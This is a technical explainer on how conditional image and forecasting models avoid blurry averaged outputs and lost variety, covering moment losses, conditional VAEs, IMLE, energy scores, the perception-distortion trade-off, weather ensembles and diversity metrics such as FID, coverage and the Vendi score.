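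$$\mathcal L_{1}=\mathbb E\big[(x-\tilde\mu)^2\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{2}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{(x-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log\tilde\sigma^2\right].$$

L₂ is the likelihood under a bell curve with a fitted width, except that the centre and width come from the generator's own samples. A finch generator that draws seven black heads for every three red ones has the right mean and is no longer fully penalised for its variety. A small penalty remains because the mean of K samples has variance Var(y)/K. With K = 24, this adds 0.035 to the error instead of 0.85.

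The plain version was unstable. It never worked for filling in missing parts of faces, and it often diverged when enlarging faces with K = 12. A "proxy" version first trains a separate network to predict the mean and variance of the real pictures, then trains the generator so that the mean and variance of its samples match those predictions. This version was as stable as ordinary reconstruction.

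The next table gives the results on Cityscapes. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between outputs with the same condition. LPIPS compares two images using the features of a trained network. For realism, people saw each picture for half a second and judged whether it was real. A score of 1 means they could not tell real pictures from generated ones, and 0 means they made no mistakes.

| Model | Realism | Diversity |
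|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix with noise | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| BicycleGAN | 0.16 | 0.191 |
| Moment loss, mean only | 0.54 | 0.299 |
| Moment loss, mean and variance | 0.14 | 0.453 |
| Proxy loss, mean only | 0.49 | 0.519 |
| Proxy loss, mean and variance | 0.44 | 0.388 |

BicycleGAN, an earlier remedy, trains an extra network to recover z from the picture. Matching the variance as well brought no clear benefit. The gains were much smaller on faces, where diversity rose from 0.005 to 0.050 for enlargement, with a slight loss of realism, and from 0.004 to 0.060 for filling in missing parts.

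The moment loss allows varied outputs but cannot ensure that they follow the right distribution. A fixed output of 0.4 has the correct mean, and the broad bell curve around 0.4 has the correct mean and variance. Only the GAN term can rule these out. *Multimodal Image Synthesis* later used the method to enlarge photographs eightfold and found that the results had obvious artefacts and were inconsistent with the small input picture.

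### Rewarding different outputs for different noise

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, took a more direct route. They draw two noise inputs for the same condition and measure how far apart the outputs are, relative to the distance between the inputs:

$$\mathcal L_z=\mathbb E_{z_1,z_2}\left[\min\left(\frac{\lVert G(c,z_1)-G(c,z_2)\rVert}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert},\,\tau\right)\right].$$

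Training minimises the usual GAN and reconstruction losses minus λ times this quantity, which the cap τ keeps from growing without limit. They attribute collapse to the effect of each training step on neighbouring noise inputs. When a step moves the output for one z towards a particular picture, it also moves the outputs for nearby values of z. The less the output varies with z, the larger this neighbourhood can be, so a generator that has begun to ignore its noise can quickly come to ignore it completely.

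On a task that turns labelled layouts into pictures, the penalty raised LPIPS from 0.01 to 0.18. It also lowered FID, a distance between sets of generated and real images (lower is better), from 85 to 57. BicycleGAN reached an LPIPS of 0.15 and an FID of 63. The penalty is easy to add to an existing model, and at λ = 8 it did not visibly harm the pictures.

The reward contains no information about how varied the data are. In the finch data, two random birds have different head colours 42% of the time. Equal numbers of black and red heads would raise this to 50%, so the reward favours equal numbers. It also favours heads that are blacker or redder than any real one. At λ = 20, the FID of Yang and colleagues' model rose to 191, while LPIPS reached only 0.20. The kind of variety also depends on how difference is measured. When Yang and colleagues compared pixels, a model filling in faces varied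 little except in overall skin colour. When they compared features from the discriminator instead, the model produced different expressions and identities.

### Conditional variational autoencoders

Noise cannot help a model predict a photograph if it is drawn independently of that photograph during training. The *conditional variational autoencoder*, which Sohn, Yan and Lee described in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, avoids this problem. During training, a *recognition network* q takes the condition c and the real output, and produces a suitable noise value z. A *decoder* then reconstructs the output from c and z. If the output shows a red-headed finch, q can produce a z that represents red, which helps the decoder reconstruct the picture. To generate a new picture, the model draws z from a *prior* p(z|c), which does not depend on any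 picture.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x\mid c)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x,c)}\big[\log p(x\mid c,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the picture. The KL term keeps the recognition network's distribution over z close to the prior. Averaged over the data, this term is at least as large as the information z carries about the picture, so using z incurs a penalty.

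Encoding the finch's head colour in z adds 0.61 nats to the loss. Knowing the colour also reduces the squared error of the predicted picture by 0.84. If the decoder is a bell curve of width s around that picture, as it usually is, this lowers the loss by 0.84/(2s²) nats. With s = 0.1 the reduction is 42 nats, far more than the 0.61 added. With s = 1 it is only 0.42 nats, so the model has a lower loss if it leaves the colour out of z.

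This failure is called *posterior collapse*. The recognition network returns the prior for every picture, and in the extreme case z carries no information about the data, as *λ-VAE* (2026) explains. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for unconditional models. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. When the data are a single number, that eigenvalue is their variance, so in the finch example collapse would occur when s² is above 0.85. The decoder can then produce only one output for the class, and the best one is the class mean.

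A very flexible decoder can leave z unused for a different reason. A PixelCNN can represent both black and red heads without z, so encoding the colour in z would add a penalty to the training loss without improving the fit. The outputs still vary, because the decoder itself makes random choices.

Blur is a separate problem that can occur even when the decoder uses z. The recognition network's choices are random, so the same z may sometimes stand for a black head and sometimes for a red one. If both are equally likely at some z, a decoder with a single bell curve centres it at 0, between the colours. This fits the complaint by He, Schiele and Fritz, in *Diverse Conditional Image Generation by Stochastic Regression with Latent Drop-Out Codes*, that conditional variational autoencoders suffer from "mode-mixing". Changing z while keeping the condition fixed can distinguish the two problems. If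 the decoder's predicted picture stays the same, z is unused. If the pictures change but each is soft or blended, the decoder is averaging over details that z doesn't determine.

Sohn and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the value of the recognition network. Their models saw one, two or three quarters of a handwritten digit and had to predict the rest. The score was the negative log-likelihood of the true picture, so lower is better:

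| Quarters shown | Network without noise | Noise, no recognition network | Conditional variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| 2 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 21.0 |

Adding noise alone brought no improvement. The model without a recognition network maximised the average of log p(x|c, z) over random z, so each z again had to account for every possible picture. The true log-likelihood averages before taking the logarithm, so different values of z can account for different pictures. The full model helped most when the visible part left the most possibilities open. On a task with one right answer, marking the outline of a bird, the model without a recognition network was the most accurate of the paper's methods.

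### Pulling only the nearest output

*Conditional implicit maximum likelihood estimation*, or conditional IMLE, connects the noise to the picture without a recognition network. For each training pair it draws m noise inputs, generates m outputs and moves only the output nearest to the real picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[\sum_i \min_{j\le m} d\big(G_\theta(c_i,z_{ij}),\,x_i\big)\right],$$

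where d is a distance between images and θ stands for the network's parameters. Suppose that a finch generator begins with all its outputs near 0.4. A red-headed photograph pulls on whichever output happens to be lowest, and a black-headed one pulls on the highest. Small accidental differences therefore grow into two clusters, whereas squared error would remove them. The outputs that were not nearest stay out of the comparison, so a black head costs nothing when the photograph shows a red one.

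He and colleagues had used a similar rule with a set of alternative outputs, updating only the best. They also gave the model several real answers for one input by using pictures from training examples with similar conditions.

*Multimodal Image Synthesis* applied conditional IMLE to street scenes from the video game GTA-5. The LPIPS distance between outputs for the same layout was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for an existing network with added noise. Without the extra weight given to rare colours in training, the distance was 0.17. Viewers found more obvious artefacts in the existing network's pictures 64% of the time.

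The method can get the proportions wrong. Treat each head colour as a single value and let the generator draw red with probability r. With m draws, it misses a black-headed photograph with probability rᵐ and a red-headed one with probability (1 − r)ᵐ, so the expected error is proportional to

$$0.7\,r^{m}+0.3\,(1-r)^{m}.$$

For m = 10, this is lowest at r = 0.48, although only 30% of the birds are red. Increasing m moves the best r even closer to one half, because a few black heads among many outputs are enough to match any black-headed photograph. Makabe and colleagues note more generally that with a fixed number of candidates, the true distribution may not get the best score. Each training example also requires m outputs instead of one.

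### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

Nearest-output training is still in use. *IMLE Policy* (2025) applies it to robot control and *WIMLE* (2026) to predicting what may happen next in a simulated environment. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) used it to build an image generator that needs only one pass through the network and reaches an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes. Sometimes, by chance, none of the random outputs resembles a given photograph, and under squared error these bad matches dominate training. Vashist and Li fixed this with a loss that limits the influence of large errors, which reduced FID from 31 to 14 in a test on flower pictures.

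Moment reconstruction and the diversity penalty have a close modern relative in the *energy score*. For two independent outputs y and y′ with the same condition, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb E\,|y-x|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,|y-y'|.$$

A larger difference between outputs lowers the score, as in Yang and colleagues' penalty, but here the weight of that difference is fixed at one half. With that weight, only the true distribution has the lowest expected score. For the finch, the correct mixture scores 0.45, black heads alone 0.62, the median 0.65 and the blend 0.84.

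This fails if the distances are squared. Half the expected squared difference between two outputs is Var(y), so it cancels the variance term in the decomposition and leaves only the comparison of means. The result is the mean-only moment loss with unlimited samples, which has the same value for the blend and the correct mixture. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) notes this difference between powers of 2 and powers below 2, and uses the score to generate images piece by piece. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses it for text. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) uses it for a diffusion model, with an adjustable weight that trades accuracy against diversity. The guarantee is lost if the weight departs from its standard value.

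Makabe and colleagues compared several losses on a problem with two equally likely branches of correct answers. With squared error, 0.7% of outputs fell within three standard deviations of either branch, compared with 91.9% for nearest-of-eight training and 96.2% for the energy score. A flow model, which builds its output in steps, reached 97.1% with ten steps. This measure detects outputs that blend the two branches, but it would not reveal that a model had dropped one of them, and each result comes from one training run. On simulated robot tasks, the success rate was 91.8% with the energy score, 86.6% with nearest-of-eight training, and 89.1% with the ten-step flow model.

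### When the style code contains the class

A latent variable can also have too much influence. Some models describe an image by a class code and a style code. To generate an image of a given class, the model draws a class code for that class and independently draws a style code from a bell curve shared by all classes. This works only if style codes carry no information about the class. The usual training term compares the bell curve with the distribution of style codes pooled over all classes.

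Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, show that this comparison guarantees nothing about individual classes. Suppose every picture of a 3 gets a positive style code and every picture of a 5 a negative one. Together the codes can form a perfect bell curve, although the sign reveals the digit. Write h for the class code, w for the style code, q for the distribution of codes from real images and p for the one used in sampling. The total mismatch, averaged over the classes c, is

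$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\|p(w)\big)+I(w;c)+\mathbb E_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h|c)\|p(h|c)\big)+I(h;w\mid c),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The usual comparison controls only the mismatch between q(w) and p(w). Independent sampling also requires that the style code reveal nothing about the class, that the class codes follow their own prior, and that the two codes be unrelated within each class.

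The audit covered five models trained on handwritten digits. In all of them, a simple linear classifier could identify the digit from the style code with 74% to 100% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The model that Bach and colleagues studied most closely had passed the usual checks, reconstructing images almost perfectly and sorting digits by class code with 99% accuracy. Yet it generated the requested digit only 16% of the time, and its mistakes were often clean pictures of another digit. When they combined the class code of one digit with the style code of another, the result showed the style code's digit 96.5% of the time. The reconstruction check missed this fault because it always uses a class code and a style code from the same image.

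Matching the style codes to the bell curve separately for each class raised the share of correct digits to 66%. A stronger method brought the linear classifier down to 21%, but the codes remained just as dependent on each other within each class. (Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run.)

The sampling could also be repaired without retraining. Drawing style codes from a bell curve fitted to the requested class, then narrowed to a quarter of its spread, gave the right digit 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same repair reached only 41% and visibly reduced variety within classes. Reusing the style codes of real training images from the requested class reached 88%, with more than twice the measured diversity.

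## Average error against realism in restoration and forecasting

The mean is the right output for some tasks, even though the class mean is a useless picture of a finch. If a power company must forecast tomorrow's wind speed as a single number, and its losses grow with the square of its error, it should choose the average of the possible speeds. Averaging does no harm here because a speed halfway between two possible speeds is usually possible too.

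Blau and Michaeli (2017) point out in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that some uses of image restoration, such as medical imaging, may require accuracy, while others favour a picture that looks natural. These aims conflict, and for squared error the size of the conflict can be calculated.

### Why a realistic answer has twice the error

The expected squared error of a random output is the sum of the data's variance, the output's variance, and the squared distance between the output's average and the class mean. A fresh draw from the correct conditional distribution has the same variance as the data, and its average is the class mean, so its expected squared error is twice the data's variance. The class mean itself has half that error, because it doesn't vary. The same holds for whole images, whose squared error is the sum of the squared errors of their pixels.

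For the finch, the average squared error is 1.70 for a randomly drawn bird and 0.85 for the average prediction. Comparing random pairs of birds confirms the first figure. Two birds have the same head colour 58% of the time, and their squared error then averages 0.02 because only their shades differ. The other 42% of the time it averages 4.02, so the weighted average is 1.70.

Image researchers usually report squared error as the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. Doubling the squared error lowers the PSNR by about 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods of enlarging photographs and found that the most realistic scored about 3 decibels lower than the most accurate.

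### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli define *distortion* as the average dissimilarity between an original image x and its restoration x̂, E[Δ(x, x̂)], where Δ can be squared error or any other measure. They define the *perceptual index* as a distance d between the distribution of all restored images and the distribution of all natural ones. One choice of d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With this choice, an ideal observer guessing whether an image is real or restored, when both are equally likely, is right with probability ½ + ½d.

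The best realism available at distortion D or below is

$$P(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid c)} d\big(p_x,\,p_{\hat x}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\Delta(x,\hat x)]\le D .$$

This function never increases as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion only adds candidate methods. It is also convex for most common choices of d. If a coin toss decides which of the best methods for two distortion levels restores each image, the distortion of this mixture is the average of the two methods' distortions, and its distance from natural images is at most the average of their distances. The curve therefore lies on or below the straight line between the two points.

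The curve could still be flat if the most accurate method were already perfectly realistic. Another of their theorems shows that this is exceptional when the damaged image does not determine the original and only one method has the lowest distortion. Even if that method's outputs match the distribution of natural images, an arbitrarily small change in the data can destroy the match.

Measures other than squared error are also affected. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of pictures, about one in eleven of them blank and the rest handwritten digits. The restoration with the lowest squared error was blurry. Choosing the most probable original avoided the blur, but more of the results were blank as the noise increased, which is an example of mode dropping. The blank pictures were all identical, while the digits came from 54,000 different pictures, so a blank was far more probable than any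 individual digit.

The theorem limits only the best possible methods, so a method far from the limit can reduce distortion and improve realism at the same time. The trade-off is also less severe for some distortion measures than for others. More importantly for variety, the perceptual index pools the restorations of all inputs, so a method can have perfect realism even if it always gives the same output for a given input.

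### The lowest error with perfect realism

Suppose that 100 photographs of finches are so blurred that each head looks merely dark or light. Of the 70 that look dark, 63 show black-headed birds and 7 show red-headed ones. Of the 30 that look light, 7 show black heads and 23 show red. Ignoring the small differences of shade, three ways of restoring the head colour compare as follows:

| Restoration | Squared error | Pooled outputs | Variety for one photograph |
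|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.47 | Blends at 0.8 and −0.53 | None |
| Random draw given the photograph | 0.93 | 70% black, 30% red | Correct |
| Dark becomes black, light becomes red | 0.56 | 70% black, 30% red | None |

The simple rule in the last row picks the wrong colour for 14 birds in 100, each with a squared error of 4. Its pooled outputs match the data exactly, so its perceptual index is perfect, and its error is much lower than that of random draws. It does this by dropping a mode for every photograph. For example, one in ten of the heads that look dark is really red, but the rule never outputs red for them.

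Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the lowest possible error for the general case. They measure realism with the *Wasserstein-2 distance*, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. Let D* be the squared error of the conditional mean and P* the distance between the distribution of these means and the distribution of real images. The lowest squared error at perceptual index P is then

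$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2\quad\text{for } P\le P^*.$$

The error of any restoration is D* plus its average squared distance from the conditional mean. For perfect realism, the restorations must have the same distribution as real images, so the task is to move the conditional means onto that distribution with the smallest average squared distance. This is an *optimal transport* problem, and P*² is defined as that smallest value. Moving each mean to its own original gives an average squared distance of D*, so P*² is never larger than D*, and perfect realism can be achieved with an error of at most 2D*. In the blurred-photograph example, the means at 0.8 move to +1 and those at −0.53 move to −1, which adds 0.09 to the D* of 0.47.

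In the original finch example, every request has the same mean of 0.4, so the squared distance P*² is 0.85 and random draws are optimal. Freirich and colleagues conclude that random draws are unusually good here compared with most restoration problems. Under a simplifying assumption that suits natural images, random draws are optimal when each component of the image is either fully recoverable from the input or not recoverable at all.

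The formula also shows that the first gains in realism add little error. Moving a finch model's outputs from 0.4 a tenth of the way towards correct random draws raises its error by only 0.0085. Freirich and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted average of the two extreme methods' outputs gives the best method for any point between them. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses this result to move along the curve. But "best" here depends on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outputs lie from real ones. Halfway along the curve, the finches cluster around 0.7 and −0.3, so they are partial blends again.

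### Starting from the mean

*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) turns this theory into a restoration method with two networks. The first is trained on squared error, so it predicts the conditional mean. The second is a flow model, which moves a point step by step along a learned velocity. Flow models usually start from random noise, but this one starts from the predicted mean plus a little noise, and is trained to move along the straight line from there to the original picture. To restore a picture, the method predicts the mean, adds the noise and follows the flow, using 25 steps in the main tests.

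The flow only approximates optimal transport. Ohayon and colleagues prove that, without the added noise, its outputs are perfectly realistic and their error is no larger than that of random draws. They show that the flow moves the means no further, on average, than the distance to their own originals. The proof assumes that the flow has exactly one path from each starting point. This assumption fails for the plain finch request, where all paths would start at 0.4 but some would have to end at black and others at red. The noise separates the starting points, but too much raises the error and too little makes the pictures less realistic.

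On 3,000 faces damaged by blur, shrinking, noise and compression, the new method had the best FID (37.46) and the best PSNR (26.37) of the eleven methods compared. DifFace, an earlier diffusion method, came closest in FID with 38.43, but its PSNR of 24.80 corresponds to roughly 40% more squared error. The new method ranked in the top three on all nine measures. None of these measures shows how much repeated restorations of the same face differ, and the method's only source of variety is the added noise.

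A controlled experiment by Ohayon and colleagues suggests that much of the gain comes from the starting point. They trained several flow models with the same architecture and settings. One received the predicted mean as an extra input but started from random noise, which in theory gives the same error as any other random draw. The model that started from the mean had a clearly lower error in most tasks, and its results were just as realistic. For removing noise, however, starting from the damaged picture worked about as well as starting from the mean.

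### Many small restoration steps

Delbracio and Milanfar reached a similar design from a simpler idea. Many sharp pictures could lie behind a badly blurred one, but there are far fewer plausible versions of the same picture with slightly less blur. Averaging over those should do little harm. Their method, *inversion by direct iteration*, mixes the original x and the damaged picture y in varying proportions:

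$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,y .$$

A network F learns to predict the original from any such mixture. Restoration starts at t = 1, with the damaged picture, and repeats the update

$$\hat x_{t-\delta}=\frac{\delta}{t}\,F(\hat x_t,t)+\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{t}\Big)\hat x_t .$$

With ten steps, δ is 0.1. The first step moves the picture one-tenth of the way towards the predicted original, the second moves it one-ninth of the way from there towards a new prediction, and the last moves it all the way to the final prediction. Each prediction depends on the picture so far, so a small early lean towards one valid answer can grow until the other answers are no longer plausible. With a single step, the method is ordinary regression.

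The number of steps thus controls the balance between low error and sharp detail. Delbracio and Milanfar report these results for photographs that were out of focus:

| Steps | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75 | 0.206 | 40.80 |
| 2 | 24.74 | 0.201 | 23.29 |
| 4 | 24.55 | 0.195 | 17.92 |
| 10 | 24.24 | 0.188 | 15.68 |
| 50 | 23.89 | 0.186 | 16.12 |
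| 500 | 23.77 | 0.189 | 16.53 |

The second step lowers FID by over 40% with almost no loss in PSNR, which fits the theory that the first gains in realism add little error. Ten steps raise the squared error by about 12% in all. Beyond ten steps, FID gets slightly worse as well, probably because small errors accumulate.

On motion-blurred photographs, ten steps gave an FID of 3.55 and a PSNR of 31.49. The most accurate one-step network in the comparison had a higher PSNR, 33.71, but a worse FID, 17.87.

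Restoring an image in small steps does not always prevent blur. When Delbracio and Milanfar enlarged photographs fourfold, the results stayed blurry until they added a little noise to the input. In the finch example, suppose every bird's damaged picture has the same value, 0, and the network predicts the mean. The first of ten steps then leads to 0.04, but the training mixtures for that stage lie around +0.1 and −0.1, with a spread of 0.01, so the network has never trained on anything like 0.04. Every restoration also starts at the same point and follows the same rule, so they all produce the same bird.

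### Blur in weather forecasts

A weather model is conditioned on the current state of the atmosphere and predicts a later state. Small uncertainties grow with time, so one starting state can lead to many possible outcomes, and the number increases the further ahead the model predicts.

Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm at one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1. The wrong forecast is penalized twice because it misses the real storm and also predicts a false one, which meteorologists call the *double penalty*. Forecasting no storm also gives an error of 1, while forecasting half a storm at each town gives 0.5, even though half-strength wind is only possible at either town separately, not at both together.

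A *power spectrum* shows how much a weather map varies at each length scale, so it can reveal blur. *FastNet* (2025) reports that a model trained on squared error loses variation at wavelengths shorter than about 4,000 km, and loses more as the forecast reaches further ahead. Fine-tuning with a loss that also depends on the spectrum reduced the blur and raised the root-mean-square error by only a few per cent. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), training on absolute error instead made medium-sized features somewhat sharper but still smoothed out the fine ones.

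The effect also differs between variables. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) found that models trained on squared error had too little variation in temperature and humidity, but too much at some wavelengths in *geopotential*, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces. The excess came from the spacing of the network's internal mesh.

A single forecast, however sharp, doesn't show which other outcomes are possible. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that are meant to be draws from the conditional distribution. Many neural ensembles add random noise inside the network, which is trained to minimize the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), the energy score for a single number.

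Training can use as few as two forecasts at a time, but it usually applies the score to each grid point separately. As with the patchwork T-shirt, the score then does not measure whether the points fit together. In the two-town example, an ensemble could place a storm at each town independently with probability one half. A quarter of its forecasts would then show two storms and a quarter would show none, yet its expected score would be the same as the correct ensemble's.

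Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, compared three training objectives for a model of the Nordic region with grid points 2.5 km apart. Squared error made the maps too smooth. CRPS at each grid point had the opposite fault, with too much variation at small scales and maps that did not hold together. Adding the same score for the map's *Fourier coefficients*, which describe waves across the whole region, produced coherent maps. (The comparison is not perfectly even, since the version without this addition skipped the final training on longer forecasts.)

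When evaluated against weather station observations, the full version's CRPS was 13% lower than that of a physics-based ensemble for temperature and 10% lower for pressure. The differences for wind and rain were smaller, and the model underestimated the peak winds of a severe storm.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic methods on one global architecture. The first used diffusion, the second *stochastic interpolants*, which build the forecast from the current weather in many small random steps, and the third CRPS with an added spectral term. The tests covered 28 starting dates in 2020, with 56 forecasts per date reaching 15 days ahead, and measured CRPS, the error of the ensemble average and the *spread-skill ratio*.

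This ratio divides the spread of the ensemble by the root-mean-square error of its average. If the truth behaves like one more draw, the two are equal and the ratio is 1. A correct finch model has a spread of 0.92 and an error of 0.92, while a model that always outputs 0.4 has a ratio of 0. (The ratio is a weak test for concentration. A finch model with the right colours but only a fifth of the spread within each colour would still score 0.99.)

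All three versions beat the European physics-based ensemble on most variables. The version with stochastic interpolants also beat GenCast, a leading diffusion model, for about the first seven days, after which the difference was not statistically significant. In a test on Storm Dennis, a severe storm of February 2020, its individual forecasts had nearly the right spectrum from two to five days ahead. They had slightly too little variation at the finest scales, but this shortfall did not grow with time as it did in *FastNet*.

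The CRPS version took 3.3 seconds per six-hour step on one processor, compared with 88 for diffusion and 94 for stochastic interpolants, but its ensembles had too little spread. The correct distribution has the lowest expected CRPS at each grid point, so the score itself does not favour too little spread. Kossaifi and colleagues suspect that during training the term that pulls forecasts towards the truth outweighs the one that pushes them apart.

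*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the single-step forecast and the CRPS, but also trains the network to forecast from noisy versions of the future state. Ordinary CRPS training is the special case where the network gets no information about the future.

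## Measuring variety within a class

Collections of captioned photographs usually have only one photograph per caption, so researchers can't directly measure how much the valid pictures for a caption differ. Instead, they compare a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. A trained network first turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its *features*, which should be close together for pictures that look similar. Comparing pixels would be of little use, because moving a bird slightly to the left changes most of them.

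### FID, precision, recall and coverage

FID, the *Fréchet Inception distance*, uses features from Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If μ is the mean of the features and Σ their covariance, with r for real and g for generated pictures, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single number this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

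Precision, recall and coverage use neighbours instead. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compare 41 image generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They draw a ball around each picture, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same set, real or generated. *Precision* is the share of generated pictures that lie in the ball of at least one real picture. *Recall* is the share of real pictures that lie in the ball of at least one generated picture. *Coverage* is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture.

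The next table gives approximate values for the finch, with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated birds and the number x in place of network features:

| Outputs for "a Gouldian finch" | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the data | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One broad bell curve around 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Black heads only | 1.04 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
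| Both colours, spread 0.02 | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The same, but 2% of birds have spread 0.1 | 0.00003 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The Fréchet distance detects the constant blend and the missing red heads, but it barely detects concentration. It does not detect the broad bell curve, because that curve has the right mean and variance. Precision detects blends but not a lack of variety. Recall and coverage fall when a mode is missing.

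The last two rows show how isolated outputs can inflate recall. An isolated output has distant neighbours, so its ball is large. Just 200 such outputs among 10,000 raise recall from 0.6 to almost 1, although the other 9,800 are as alike as before. Coverage hardly changes because it uses the small balls around the real birds.

### Many-to-one collapse

*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* reports this pattern in trained models. The GAN's task was to reproduce points spread evenly around a ring. With a common penalty that stabilises training, it reached a recall of 0.948 but a coverage of only 0.372, because its outputs bunched on short arcs.

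The proposed remedy trains an extra network to identify which noise input in a batch produced each output. This is impossible when several noise inputs give the same output, so training the generator to make the task easier pushes those outputs apart. On the ring, a GAN with this term instead of the penalty reached coverage of 0.851 and recall of 0.962.

On CIFAR-10, with the class as the condition, the remedy raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731. Precision and recall barely changed, going from 0.673 to 0.677 and from 0.425 to 0.423, so checking only those two would have missed the improvement. FID improved a little, from 9.2 to 8.6. A method that rewards distance between outputs, similar to the penalty of Yang and colleagues, did worse than no remedy, with a coverage of 0.46.

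The gain nearly vanished when the discriminator received randomly altered versions of the pictures, a standard way to stabilise GANs. Coverage was then 0.780 for the ordinary model and 0.784 with the remedy. The paper takes coverage as evidence of variety within classes. That is plausible here, but one figure for ten classes can't show which of them became more varied.

### How a good overall score hides narrow classes

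Suppose a model covers 1,000 classes and generates the same perfect picture every time for a given class. The whole set of pictures still looks varied because the classes, such as sharks and volcanoes, look different from each other.

The *Vendi score* makes the problem easy to see. It estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set, using a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If the eigenvalues of K/n are λ₁, …, λₙ for n pictures, the score is

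$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

A set of ten completely different pictures scores 10. A set with seven identical pictures of a black-headed finch and three identical pictures of a red-headed one gives eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3, and a score of 1.84.

Stein and colleagues computed the score for single classes and for the whole set. They compared two sets of samples from DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The sets differ only in the strength of classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that makes pictures fit their class more closely but vary less. The DINOv2 network learned its features without class labels. In the last three rows, the first column is for real pictures held out of training.

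| Measure | Real pictures | Guidance 1.5 | Guidance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score per class, DINOv2 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Vendi score of the whole set, DINOv2 | 763 | 689 | 672 |
| Vendi score of the whole set, Inception | 89 | 89 | 130 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Strong guidance reduced the effective number of pictures in a class by 60%. The score for the whole set fell by 2% with one network's features and rose by 46% with the other's, presumably because the classes had become more distinct.

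Coverage also failed to show the loss of variety, while recall did show it, the reverse of what happened with the GANs. The number of pictures per class probably explains this. With 10,000 real pictures from 1,000 classes, each picture has only about nine others in its class, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is a fairly typical member of the class. The average squared distance from a real picture to the class mean is only half that to a random member of the class. An output whose features equal the mean would therefore lie in most of the balls around the real pictures and count towards both precision and coverage. As a result, when a class has few real pictures, coverage can be high even if the outputs are all close to the class mean.

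Stein and colleagues chose the Vendi score per class, which they computed from 100 pictures of each class. This is rarely possible with captions, since almost every caption is different.

### Conditional entropy from similarities

*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) notes that most measures come from work on models without a condition, and that those for prompted models mainly assess quality and the match with the prompt. Its own measure needs only one output per condition. It uses two similarity matrices, K_c for the conditions and K_x for the outputs. Write H(A) for −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. The conditional entropy is then

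$$H(x\mid c)=H\!\big(\tfrac1n K_c\odot K_x\big)-H\!\big(\tfrac1n K_c\big),$$

and its exponential is the *conditional Vendi score*. The sign ⊙ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry, so two examples count as similar only if both their conditions and their outputs are similar. The subtraction removes the variety that comes from the conditions themselves.

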